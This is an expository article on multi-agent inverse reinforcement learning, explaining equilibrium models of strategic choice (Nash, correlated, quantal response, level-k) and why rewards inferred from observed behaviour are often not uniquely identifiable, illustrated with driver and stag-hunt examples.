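# Inferring reward functions from strategic behaviour among several agents, and using them to act safely around people

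## Why goals are harder to infer when people respond to one another

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action to represent how much an agent (a person, firm, animal or machine) values it. Multi-agent IRL is the same problem for several agents whose actions affect one another, such as drivers at a junction or firms deciding whether to open in the same town. Economists have long worked on a closely related problem, and game theorists call their version inverse game theory. AI researchers care about multi-agent IRL partly because a machine that moves among people has to predict what they will do, which depends on what they expect others to do.

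### One agent

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The usual setting is a Markov decision process. In each state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

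*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data for IRL as a fixed log of triples: a state, the action an expert took there, and the state that followed. The log doesn't include rewards, so IRL has to infer them from the expert's behaviour. Kang's examples of experts include workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and pilots flying helicopters.

The inference rests on a comparison. If the expert's policy is optimal, then in every state the action the expert took must be worth at least as much as each action the expert passed over, counting the rewards still to come. Each comparison gives an inequality on the unknown reward, and any reward function that satisfies all of them is a candidate. (There are always many, among them a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.)

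All this treats the rest of the world as fixed. That is roughly true of gravity and the layout of a road, but it is true of another driver only while that driver sticks to one policy.

### Several agents

The standard model for several agents is a Markov game: they act at once, their joint action moves the world to a new state, and each receives its own reward. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the tuple

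$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, \eta, \mathbf{r}).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, and $\mathcal{A}$ collects the action sets $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_N$ of the $N$ agents. $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the agents take those actions, and $\eta$ is the distribution of the starting state. The last item, $\mathbf{r}$, holds one reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for each agent. Agent $i$ chooses its policy $\pi_i$ to maximise its own expected return,

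$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward it receives at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the game.

The expectation is over $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the policies of all $N$ agents together, but agent $i$ controls only $\pi_i$. The other agents' actions affect both its reward and the next state. Which policy is best for agent $i$ therefore depends on the others' policies, and the premise of single-agent IRL, that the expert's policy is optimal, no longer has a definite meaning. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give this as their reason for replacing optimality with an equilibrium.

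The idea of a best response still applies. Agent $i$'s best response is the policy that earns it the most while the others' policies stay fixed. Finding one is an ordinary single-agent problem, as Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) show for competing firms in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*. Averaging the reward and the transition probabilities over the other players' actions leaves a Markov decision process. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

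An observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium doesn't have to infer what each agent expected of the others, because in equilibrium each agent responds optimally to what the others actually do. This is a strong assumption about people, and many methods relax it to allow for noisy choice.

### Two drivers

Suppose two drivers meet where only one can pass, and each must choose to go or to yield without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are the same for both. For one of them, call her the person, they are:

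| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes | −10 | 2 |
| Person yields | 0 | 0 |

If the other driver goes with probability $p$, the person's expected reward is $-10p + 2(1-p)$ for going and 0 for yielding. Against a pushy driver, who goes 90% of the time, going gives her $-9 + 0.2 = -8.8$, so she yields. Against a cautious driver, who yields 90% of the time, going gives her $-1 + 1.8 = 0.8$, so she goes. Her reward function is the same in both cases, but she goes when $p$ is below $1/6$ and yields when it is above.

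Suppose an observer has recorded only the person's own actions, and only against the pushy driver, so the record shows her yielding repeatedly. Single-agent IRL infers a higher reward for yielding than for going, as if she preferred yielding. That reward predicts her actions correctly with the pushy driver but incorrectly with the cautious one.

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, give the general form of the mistake. What single-agent IRL recovers for agent $i$ is the true reward averaged over what the others happened to do,

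$$\bar{r}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. Against the pushy driver this average is −8.8 for going and 0 for yielding. The −8.8 is a blend of the person's dislike of collisions and the other driver's habits, and more recordings of the same pair will not pull the two apart.

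It helps to add information to the state, such as the other car's speed. Single-agent IRL can then fit one averaged reward for fast approaches and another for slow ones, which may be enough for a fixed population of drivers. But this covers only the kinds of driver in the recordings. It also treats the other driver as part of the environment, so it can't predict what he would do if the person began to go more often.

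An observer who models the interaction learns more from the same two meetings. If a collision is worth $-c$ to the observed driver, going first is worth $g$, and yielding is worth 0, then yielding to the pushy driver implies $0.9c \ge 0.1g$, and going against the cautious one implies $0.9g \ge 0.1c$. So $c$ is between $g/9$ and $9g$ (the true value is $5g$). This bound is loose, but because it concerns what she values, it also predicts how she will act with drivers she has never met. She will yield to anyone who goes more than 90% of the time and go against anyone who does so less than 10% of the time.

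Even exact payoffs would not determine which equilibrium a given pair of drivers will settle into. The two-driver game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always yields. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/6, which leaves both indifferent between going and yielding. In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) attribute the failure of most single-agent imitation methods in multi-agent settings to the existence of multiple equilibria and to an environment that shifts as the other agents change their policies.

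Lin and colleagues compared single-agent and multi-agent IRL on a simulated soccer game in which two players on a four-by-five grid each try to carry the ball into the other's goal. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both play minimax policies, which limit a player's worst possible result and form an equilibrium in games of this kind. The task was to infer player A's rewards from both players' complete policies. The multi-agent method's estimates were much closer to the true rewards. In a version with an added "shoot" action, single-agent IRL could not produce a reasonable estimate of A's chance of scoring from each square.

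Lin and colleagues then had a player that planned with the single-agent rewards compete against one that planned with the multi-agent rewards, across 5,000 simulated rounds of a game designed to be an even match. They tested nine combinations of the observer's prior guess about the rewards and the rule for losing the ball. In six combinations, the player with the multi-agent rewards won every round that had a winner. In the other three, that player won between 62% and 77% of such rounds.

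Judging by the equations, part of the reason is that single-agent IRL requires only that A's policy be a best response to B's, while the multi-agent method also requires that B's policy be a best response to A's. Because B's reward is A's with the sign reversed, B's choices are also evidence about A's reward. However, conditions were about as favourable as possible, since the simulated players played the equilibrium that the method assumes and the observer knew their policies exactly instead of estimating them from a few games.

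### Where the problem came from

In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked a version of the single-agent question in 1964: whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a cost function from an optimal control policy. In machine learning, the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They derived three algorithms for choosing a reward function from this set, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer who has only sample trajectories. They favoured reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

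*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) extended reward inference from one agent to several. The agents were four traffic signals in a simulator, two of them next to a highway, and the expert was a set of hand-written rules for each signal. The algorithm inferred a reward function for each signal, and a central controller then chose actions to maximise a weighted sum of the four. The number of vehicles at the signals stayed nearly constant under the learned controller, whereas it rose drastically over time under the expert's rules.

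Natarajan and colleagues warned that inferring each agent's rewards separately can fail, since what is optimal for one agent may be bad for another. Their own algorithm nevertheless solves a separate problem for each traffic signal, because the joint state space has about 40 million states. This works because the signals share a controller and do not act strategically against one another. Lin and colleagues likewise objected that the approach involves no competing agents and no game. Villin and Dimitrakakis list more recent work that still breaks the multi-agent problem into separate single-agent ones.

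Economists had reached the strategic version of this problem about twenty years earlier. They already had statistical models that recover a person's preferences from their choices, and Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) extended these to games in *Empirical models of discrete games*. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) describe the extended model as a standard choice model, except that each player's utility depends on the other players' actions.

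The typical application was market entry. If a town has exactly two pharmacies and the owners have chosen well, each makes at least as much as it would by staying out, and a third would have lost money. Comparing many towns of different sizes shows roughly how many customers a pharmacy needs and how much profit it loses to a rival. According to Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, inferring profits and entry costs from the number of active firms in this way became a basic tool of the field. The two drivers are also playing an entry game, like two owners deciding whether to open in a town with room for one pharmacy. If both enter, both lose money, while a lone entrant profits and staying out earns nothing.

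These early models were static. Aguirregabiria and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because the firms in a market today are the result of years of decisions. Later work estimated dynamic games, using an equilibrium in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state. These games are very close to Markov games. For the single-agent case, Kang proves that the dynamic choice model economists have used since the 1980s implies the same choice probabilities as a widely used form of IRL, given the same rewards and matching assumptions about noise.

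### A reward or a copy

The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a project with an explicit link to AI safety. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended a $100,000 grant to Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford. The proposal starts from the difficulty of writing rewards by hand when a designer must balance individual gain against the good of the group.

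It aims to imitate observed human behaviour and interactions. It also aims to recover explicit rewards that explain complex strategic behaviour, so that artificial agents can reason about people and "safely co-exist" with them. Its other aims are to make the techniques interpretable and to deal with irrational agents in a way that maximises safety. Ermon's group has published neural-network methods for imitation (Song and colleagues) and for recovering rewards (Yu and colleagues).

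Imitating people's behaviour is easier than inferring the reward behind it, but Yu and colleagues argue that knowing the reward has further uses. Researchers can use it to analyse and debug what an algorithm has learned and to infer what the agents intend. When the environment changes, they can also optimise the same reward again to work out new behaviour.

Suppose a self-driving car that nearly always gives way joins the road. A policy copied from the person's meetings with the pushy driver still predicts that she will yield, and both cars may end up waiting. But we can work out from the payoffs in the table that she will soon start to go.

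Ermon had already used inferred preferences in this way in *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*, a study of migratory herders in East Africa. It infers the herders' preferences from their recorded movements, then simulates what they would do under new circumstances, such as a change in available resources. Policy-makers need such forecasts, and they can't get them by assuming the herders will repeat last year's routes.

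However, the advantage depends on recovering the right reward. The −8.8 from the pushy driver is also an explicit reward, which a researcher can inspect and optimise again, but they will still get the wrong answer about the cautious driver, as they would from the copied policy.

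## Models of how people choose when outcomes depend on others

To infer rewards from actions, an observer needs a rule for predicting actions from rewards, such as Nash equilibrium in the example of the two drivers. The observer can then work out what behaviour each candidate reward function would produce and keep the candidates that match the observed behaviour.

That rule does not allow for mistakes. The observed driver gains $g$ by going first and loses $c$ in a collision. When she goes against the cautious driver, the observer concludes that $c \le 9g$. If she hesitates once and yields to him, the same reasoning gives $c \ge 9g$. Only $c = 9g$ fits both choices, although the true value of $c$ is $5g$. If she also goes once against the pushy driver, only $c = g = 0$ fits all three choices.

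### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. Drivers often don't, because they can see the same traffic light. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint actions, possibly coordinated by a shared signal, from which no agent gains by departing from its own part. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution $\sigma$ and tells each agent only its own part. In the notation of Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium if

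$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0$$

for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ the mediator might suggest and every alternative $a_i'$, where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff.

A traffic light that gives each driver green half the time meets this condition. The driver with green earns 2 by going, and the driver with red would crash if they went. Each driver earns 1 on average. In the Nash equilibrium where each driver goes with probability 1/6, each earns 0 on average and they collide in one meeting out of 36.

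The model assumes that each person knows their own payoffs and how others tend to act when that person receives a given signal, but not necessarily anyone else's payoffs. It rules out any pattern in which someone could gain by consistently replacing one action with another. In the two-driver game, going is worthwhile only if the other driver yields at least five times as often as he goes. So for each collision, there must be at least five meetings in which only the first driver goes and at least five in which only the second does. Collisions can therefore happen in at most one in 11 meetings.

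The same inequality can be used to infer limits on the payoffs from observed behaviour. Suppose two drivers with the same unknown payoffs collide in a fifth of their meetings. At most one of them can go alone in each of the other meetings, so each goes alone in at most 40% of all meetings on average. The inequality then implies that $c$ is at most $2g$.

Yu and colleagues point out that many simple learning rules lead to correlated equilibria, which makes the model plausible for people who have interacted for a long time. A computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. But the inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium usually allow a range of distributions. For games with two players and two actions each, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues write each distribution as a mixture of the range's corner points, of which there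 are five in coordination games. They then estimate the payoffs and the mixture together, choosing the values that make the recorded actions most likely.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Like Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. In the usual logit form, agent $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

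$$\pi_i(a_i) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta_i\, \bar{u}_i(a_i)\bigr)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\bigl(\beta_i\, \bar{u}_i(a_i')\bigr)}, \qquad \bar{u}_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the agent's choice precision, which economists usually write as $\lambda$. When $\beta_i$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta_i$ grows, its choices approach a best response. If one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other, the agent picks it 88% of the time with a precision of 1 and 73% of the time with a precision of 0.5. In a Markov game, the expected return from the current state onwards replaces the payoff.

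The average $\bar{u}_i$ uses the other agents' actual policies, including their mistakes, so QRE assumes that people know their own payoffs and how often others take each action. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes QRE as an equilibrium because beliefs already match behaviour, so people have nothing left to learn.

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) gives every action a positive probability, so no single choice can contradict it, but how often people choose each action can. When there are two actions, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for both, QRE predicts that people choose the better action more than half the time. Under these assumptions, a cooperation rate above 50% in a prisoner's dilemma would contradict QRE, because defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

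Goeree and colleagues compare QRE with the results of two experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma, subjects cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds, and QRE with a precision of 0.4 gives about 22%. In the other game, if exactly one of the two players conceded, that player got 2 and the other got 6. Otherwise, both got nothing. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player concedes 25% of the time. Subjects conceded 37% of the time, and QRE with the same precision gives about 40%. Goeree and colleagues caution that a precision from one experiment may not apply to another.

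Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without the condition on errors, QRE can fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications impose the condition. That is a good reply in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. In reward inference the payoffs are unknown, so even with the condition imposed, an observer who sees people cooperate 70% of the time can still fit QRE to this behaviour by concluding that they value cooperation.

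### A stag hunt with numbers

Two hunters choose at the same time between stag and hare. It takes both of them to catch a stag. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) use the following payoffs in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with the first hunter's payoff listed first:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First hunts hare | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

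If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $q$, stag is worth $3q$ and hare is worth $1-q$, a difference of $4q-1$. A QRE is a pair of probabilities of choosing stag, $p_1$ and $p_2$, that solves

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_1(4p_2-1)}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_2(4p_1-1)}}.$$

Freihaut and Ramponi report that the hunter with precision 0.5 chooses stag 78% of the time and the hunter with precision 1 chooses it 89% of the time. These figures satisfy both equations. With $p_2 = 0.89$ in the first equation, the difference in value is 2.56. Multiplying by the precision of 0.5 gives 1.28, and $1/(1+e^{-1.28}) = 0.78$. With $p_1 = 0.78$, the second equation gives $1/(1+e^{-2.12}) = 0.89$. To three decimals, the solution is $p_1 = 0.784$ and $p_2 = 0.894$.

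(Their general formula divides by these parameters instead of multiplying, which would make the precisions 2 and 1 and the answers 99.6% and 95%. The reported figures fit only if 0.5 and 1 are precisions.)

This solution is the only one. The logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4, and the difference in value changes by 4 for each unit of $q$, so a change in the $q$ that hunter $i$ expects changes their own probability by at most $\beta_i$ times as much. Applying both equations in turn therefore multiplies the gap between any two starting values by at most $\beta_1\beta_2 = 0.5$. Two different solutions would keep the same gap between them, so there can't be two.

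### When there is more than one QRE

Freihaut and Ramponi model choices as noisy because, they write, this ensures a unique equilibrium. Inference would be much simpler if each reward function led to a single prediction. But in the stag hunt, the equilibrium is unique only if choices are noisy enough.

Let both precisions be 5. Both hunters must then choose stag with the same probability $p$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-5(4p-1)})$. Trying $p = 0.008$ gives an exponent of 4.84 and a right-hand side of 0.0078, so there is a QRE with stag near 0.8%. Trying $p = 1$ gives $1/(1+e^{-15})$, which is 0.9999997, so there is another with stag near 100%. A third, at about 17%, is unstable: if the hunters expect slightly more stag than that, they respond with more still. Solving the equation for other shared precisions gives:

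| Precision of both hunters | Probability of stag in each QRE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 2.8%, 13%, over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.8%, 17%, over 99.99% |

The extra solutions appear once the shared precision passes about 3.59. As precision rises further, the three solutions approach the game's Nash equilibria, in which the hunters never choose stag, choose it a quarter of the time, or always choose it.

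An observer who assumes that all pairs of hunters play the same QRE can badly misread the data. Suppose half the recorded pairs have settled on hare and half on stag, all with a precision of 5. Overall, hunters choose stag about half the time, so if the observer knows the payoffs, the best fit is a precision near zero, as if the hunters chose at random. The data would also show that partners almost always make the same choice, but an observer who fits each hunter's choices separately will miss this.

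In any finite game, the QRE is unique when precision is low enough, because people's choices then barely respond to what they expect of others. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game, following the logit QRE continuously from random choice at zero precision leads to a single Nash equilibrium as errors vanish. In the stag hunt, that path leads to both hunters choosing stag. This method selects one equilibrium without eliminating the others, so the QRE near 0.8% still exists.

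Freihaut and Ramponi cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) for uniqueness. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that exactly one QRE exists at any positive level of noise in networks of two-player games where all the players' payoffs, after suitable positive weighting, always sum to zero. The stag hunt is not such a game, since both hunters gain when they catch a stag.

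*Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends QRE to Markov games in which each agent moves through its own states and its reward depends linearly on how often the others take each action in each state. The paper collects these dependencies in a matrix $C$ and proves that the equilibrium is unique if $C + C^\top$ is negative semidefinite, which roughly means that the agents do not reinforce one another's choices. Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition because the players' entries cancel. The stag hunt does not, because each hunter who chooses stag makes stag more attractive to the other.

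When a game has several equilibria, the one that agents reach can depend on their history. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated two learning agents in a stag hunt where hunting hare was the safer option, worth 2 if the other agent hunted stag and 1.5 if the other hunted hare. The agents began near the equilibrium where both hunt stag. When the noise in their choices rose and then fell back to zero, they switched to hare and kept hunting it. Similarly, two pairs of people with the same rewards and the same current precision could behave differently because one pair's choices were more erratic in the past.

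Another way to get a single prediction is to model how players adjust to each other. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues suppose that each player responds to the other's previous choice with logit noise. (Yu and colleagues build their neural-network method on a related process.) At any finite precision, this logit process has exactly one long-run distribution. In our stag hunt at precision 5, the players almost always choose stag in the long run. But a pair that starts on hare takes more than 200 rounds on average to reach stag, so the long-run prediction could be wrong throughout a short recording.

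### Level-k reasoning

All the equilibrium models assume that people are right about how others behave. Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 person doesn't think strategically and usually chooses at random. A level-1 person assumes that others are level-0 and responds accordingly, a level-2 person assumes that others are level-1, and so on.

A level-1 person needs to know only their own payoffs. A level-2 person also needs to know their opponent's payoffs, to work out what a level-1 opponent would do. Neither needs to know what others actually do, and they never correct their beliefs from experience.

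For this reason, level-k allows some behaviour that equilibrium rules out. A level-1 driver expects the other to go half the time, so going is worth $-5 + 1 = -4$ and she yields. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield, so she goes. A level-3 driver expects the other to go, so she yields. Two level-2 drivers would collide every time they met, whereas under correlated equilibrium drivers collide in at most one meeting in 11.

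The level-k model also rules out some behaviour that equilibrium allows. In the stag hunt, against a partner who chooses at random, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 1.5 and hunting hare 0.5. Level-1 hunters therefore choose stag, and so do hunters at every higher level. Only level-0 hunters ever choose hare, even though both hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium.

Researchers often add logit noise to level-k. With a precision of 1, hunters at levels 1, 2 and 3 choose stag 73%, 87% and 92% of the time, approaching the QRE of 94%. For each precision, noisy level-k gives a single prediction, because the reasoning starts from a fixed level 0 and stops after $k$ steps. But it depends on what the observer assumes about level 0. If level-0 hunters chose hare 90% of the time, higher levels with a precision of 5 would nearly always hunt hare.

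### How well the models fit people

Nash equilibrium often predicts people's choices poorly. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let the pot grow. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player ends the game at the first move, but Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of laboratory subjects do so.

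*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these models. It used 2,416 generated games with two players and two actions each, counting each game once from each player's side. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, and every game had at least one Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The 4,673 participants, all in the US, made 93,460 choices online. Each person played 20 different games, each against a new random opponent, and saw no results until the end. The data therefore show how people play a game the first time they see it.

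Zhu and colleagues scored each model on how well it predicted the share of people choosing each action in games that were not used to fit the model. On their scale, random choice scores 0% and a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs scores 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%.

The preprint of the same title by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) also gives scores for the basic noisy models. QRE scored 76.5%, and noisy level-1, level-2 and level-3 scored 77.5%, 76.5% and 75%. So most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium comes from allowing noise. The score changes little with how many steps ahead a model assumes people think, or whether it assumes their beliefs are correct.

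The researchers then added risk aversion and, in some models, let people misjudge how noisy others are. They also let neural networks set the noise, and the beliefs about others' noise where the model had them, separately for each game:

| Model | Same settings in every game | Settings learned for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| Level-2 with noise, risk aversion and beliefs about others' noise | 86% | 96% |
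| QRE with the same additions | 86% | 95% |

A model that also learned the mix of levels for each game reached 97%. The learned models kept the structure of QRE and level-k but dropped the assumption that people are equally precise in every game. Variation in people's own noise mattered more than variation in what they believed about others' noise.

To find out what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues related the learned noise to features of the payoffs. People were more precise when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were less precise when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when the trade-offs between actions were harder, and when payoffs varied more. These and a few other features explained about a third of the variation in noise. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people, subjects took longer and felt less sure of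 their choices in games whose features predicted greater difficulty, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

QRE did about as well as level-k, even though the subjects were playing for the first time and had no chance to learn how others behave, which should favour level-k. Drivers have had years of practice with other drivers, so these results don't show which model fits them best or how precise their choices are.

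But varying precision is a problem for reward inference whichever model is right. Suppose a person values one action 2 points above another, and her precision is 1 in easy situations and 0.5 in hard ones. She will pick the better action 88% of the time in easy situations and 73% in hard ones. A method that assumes a precision of 1 throughout will infer from her choices in hard situations that the difference in value is only 1 point.

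Some of the noise may also reflect what people value. All the structural models in the study assume that people care only about their own payoff, so any concern for the other player shows up as error. In the preprint, the feature most strongly linked to noise was how far a player's own highest possible payoff exceeded the other player's. Some of these players may have been giving up points to be fair, though unequal games may also be harder to think about.

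## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Even an observer who knows how people choose, how precise they are and how often they take each action may be unable to work out a single reward function. The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under the assumed model of choice. Some of these functions differ only in harmless ways, such as by an added constant, and a reward is identifiable if the data determine it up to such differences. Others lead to different predictions, or to opposite conclusions about what would help someone.

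### Rewards that cancel out over time

Suppose a pharmacist can open a shop, keep it open or close it, and her discount factor is 0.9 a year. We then change her rewards so that she gets 90 more in the year she opens, 10 less in each later year she stays open, and 100 less in the year she closes. If she opens and never closes, the yearly losses have a present value of 90, which cancels the gain. If she closes, the loss of 100 equals the value, in that year, of the yearly losses she avoids from then on. So she makes the same choices as before, and we can't tell from her record whether shops are expensive to open or expensive to run and close.

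This kind of change is called potential shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, write it for several agents. Choose any function $\Phi_i$ of the state, called a potential, and whenever the world moves from $s$ to $s'$, add to agent $i$'s reward

$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s).$$

In the example, the potential is 100 when the shop is open and 0 when it is closed. Over a whole sequence of states, the additions come to

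$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_i(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0),$$

because each potential enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. Lu and colleagues set the potential to zero in any state where the game ends, and in an endless game discounting shrinks the final term to nothing. That leaves $-\Phi_i(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Noisy choosers don't change their behaviour either, since their choices depend only on differences in expected return.

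The cancellation works no matter whose actions moved the world from one state to the next, so every agent can have its own potential. Lu and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. They also prove that no other bonus based on $s$ and $s'$ is safe in general, because for any other bonus there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. (Their aim was to speed up learning in games such as soccer, where rewards are rare, by adding intermediate ones.)

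A bonus that depends on how well another agent does can change which outcomes are equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium.

For a single noisy chooser, two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities, with the same transitions and discount factor, differ only by a potential-based shaping term. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002. With several agents, reward functions that produce the same behaviour can differ in other ways too.

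### Averages over what others do

Against the pushy driver, going gave the person an average payoff of −8.8. Her true payoffs for going are −10 if he also goes and 2 if he yields, and payoffs of −9 and −7 would give the same average. Her record against this driver therefore fits both pairs equally well, whatever her precision. But a person with payoffs of −9 and −7 dislikes going even when the way is clear, so she would also yield to the cautious driver.

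Freihaut and Ramponi derive an equation that contains both this ambiguity and shaping. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the policies of two agents in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), and let $\beta$ be the first agent's precision. A reward function $R$ for the first agent is feasible if and only if there is some function $V$ of the state for which

$$\sum_{b}\nu(b\mid s)\,R(s,a,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mu(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{b}\nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')$$

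in every state $s$ and for every action $a$. The observer can estimate the policies and the transition probabilities. But $V$ can be any function at all, and changing it amounts to shaping. The left side is only an average over the second agent's actions $b$. The observer can therefore pick any rewards for all but one of those actions and solve for the last.

The smallest example in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) has two states and two actions for each agent. The first agent has eight unknown payoffs, one for each combination of state and joint action. Its choices against one opponent policy provide only two equations for these payoffs, one for the difference between its two actions in each state.

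Liu and Lin show that shaping and averaging are separate problems. Watching the agent face different opponents gives new averages, but shaping can still go undetected if the transition probabilities stay the same. Changing the transition probabilities doesn't reveal a payoff that the opponent's mix of actions averages away.

### Equilibria nobody observed

If the agents play a Nash equilibrium without errors, the observer has only inequalities to work with. Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set for an observed equilibrium $\pi$ as all rewards for which

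$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

for every agent $i$, state $s$ and alternative policy $\pi_i'$, where $V_i$ is the agent's expected return from that state. Every comparison holds the other agents' policies at what the observer saw.

Suppose two hunters always hunt stag. The definition then requires only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. It places no restriction on what either would earn if the other hunted hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that satisfy it, shown here beside the stag hunt from earlier:

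| First hunter, second hunter | Stag hunt | Stag is dominant | New equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the "Stag is dominant" column, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears. It also disappears in the last column, where two new equilibria replace it. In each of these, one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare. In the real stag hunt, a pair that did this would catch nothing.

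The new equilibria depend on an exact tie, since a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 either way. A game with two players and two actions each requires this tie, because the record implies that stag is at least as good as hare against a stag hunter, so the mismatched pairs can be equilibria only if the two are equal. An observer can also make wrong predictions without any ties. If stag were really dominant, the ordinary stag hunt payoffs would still fit the record, but an observer who inferred them would wrongly predict that some pairs could settle on hare.

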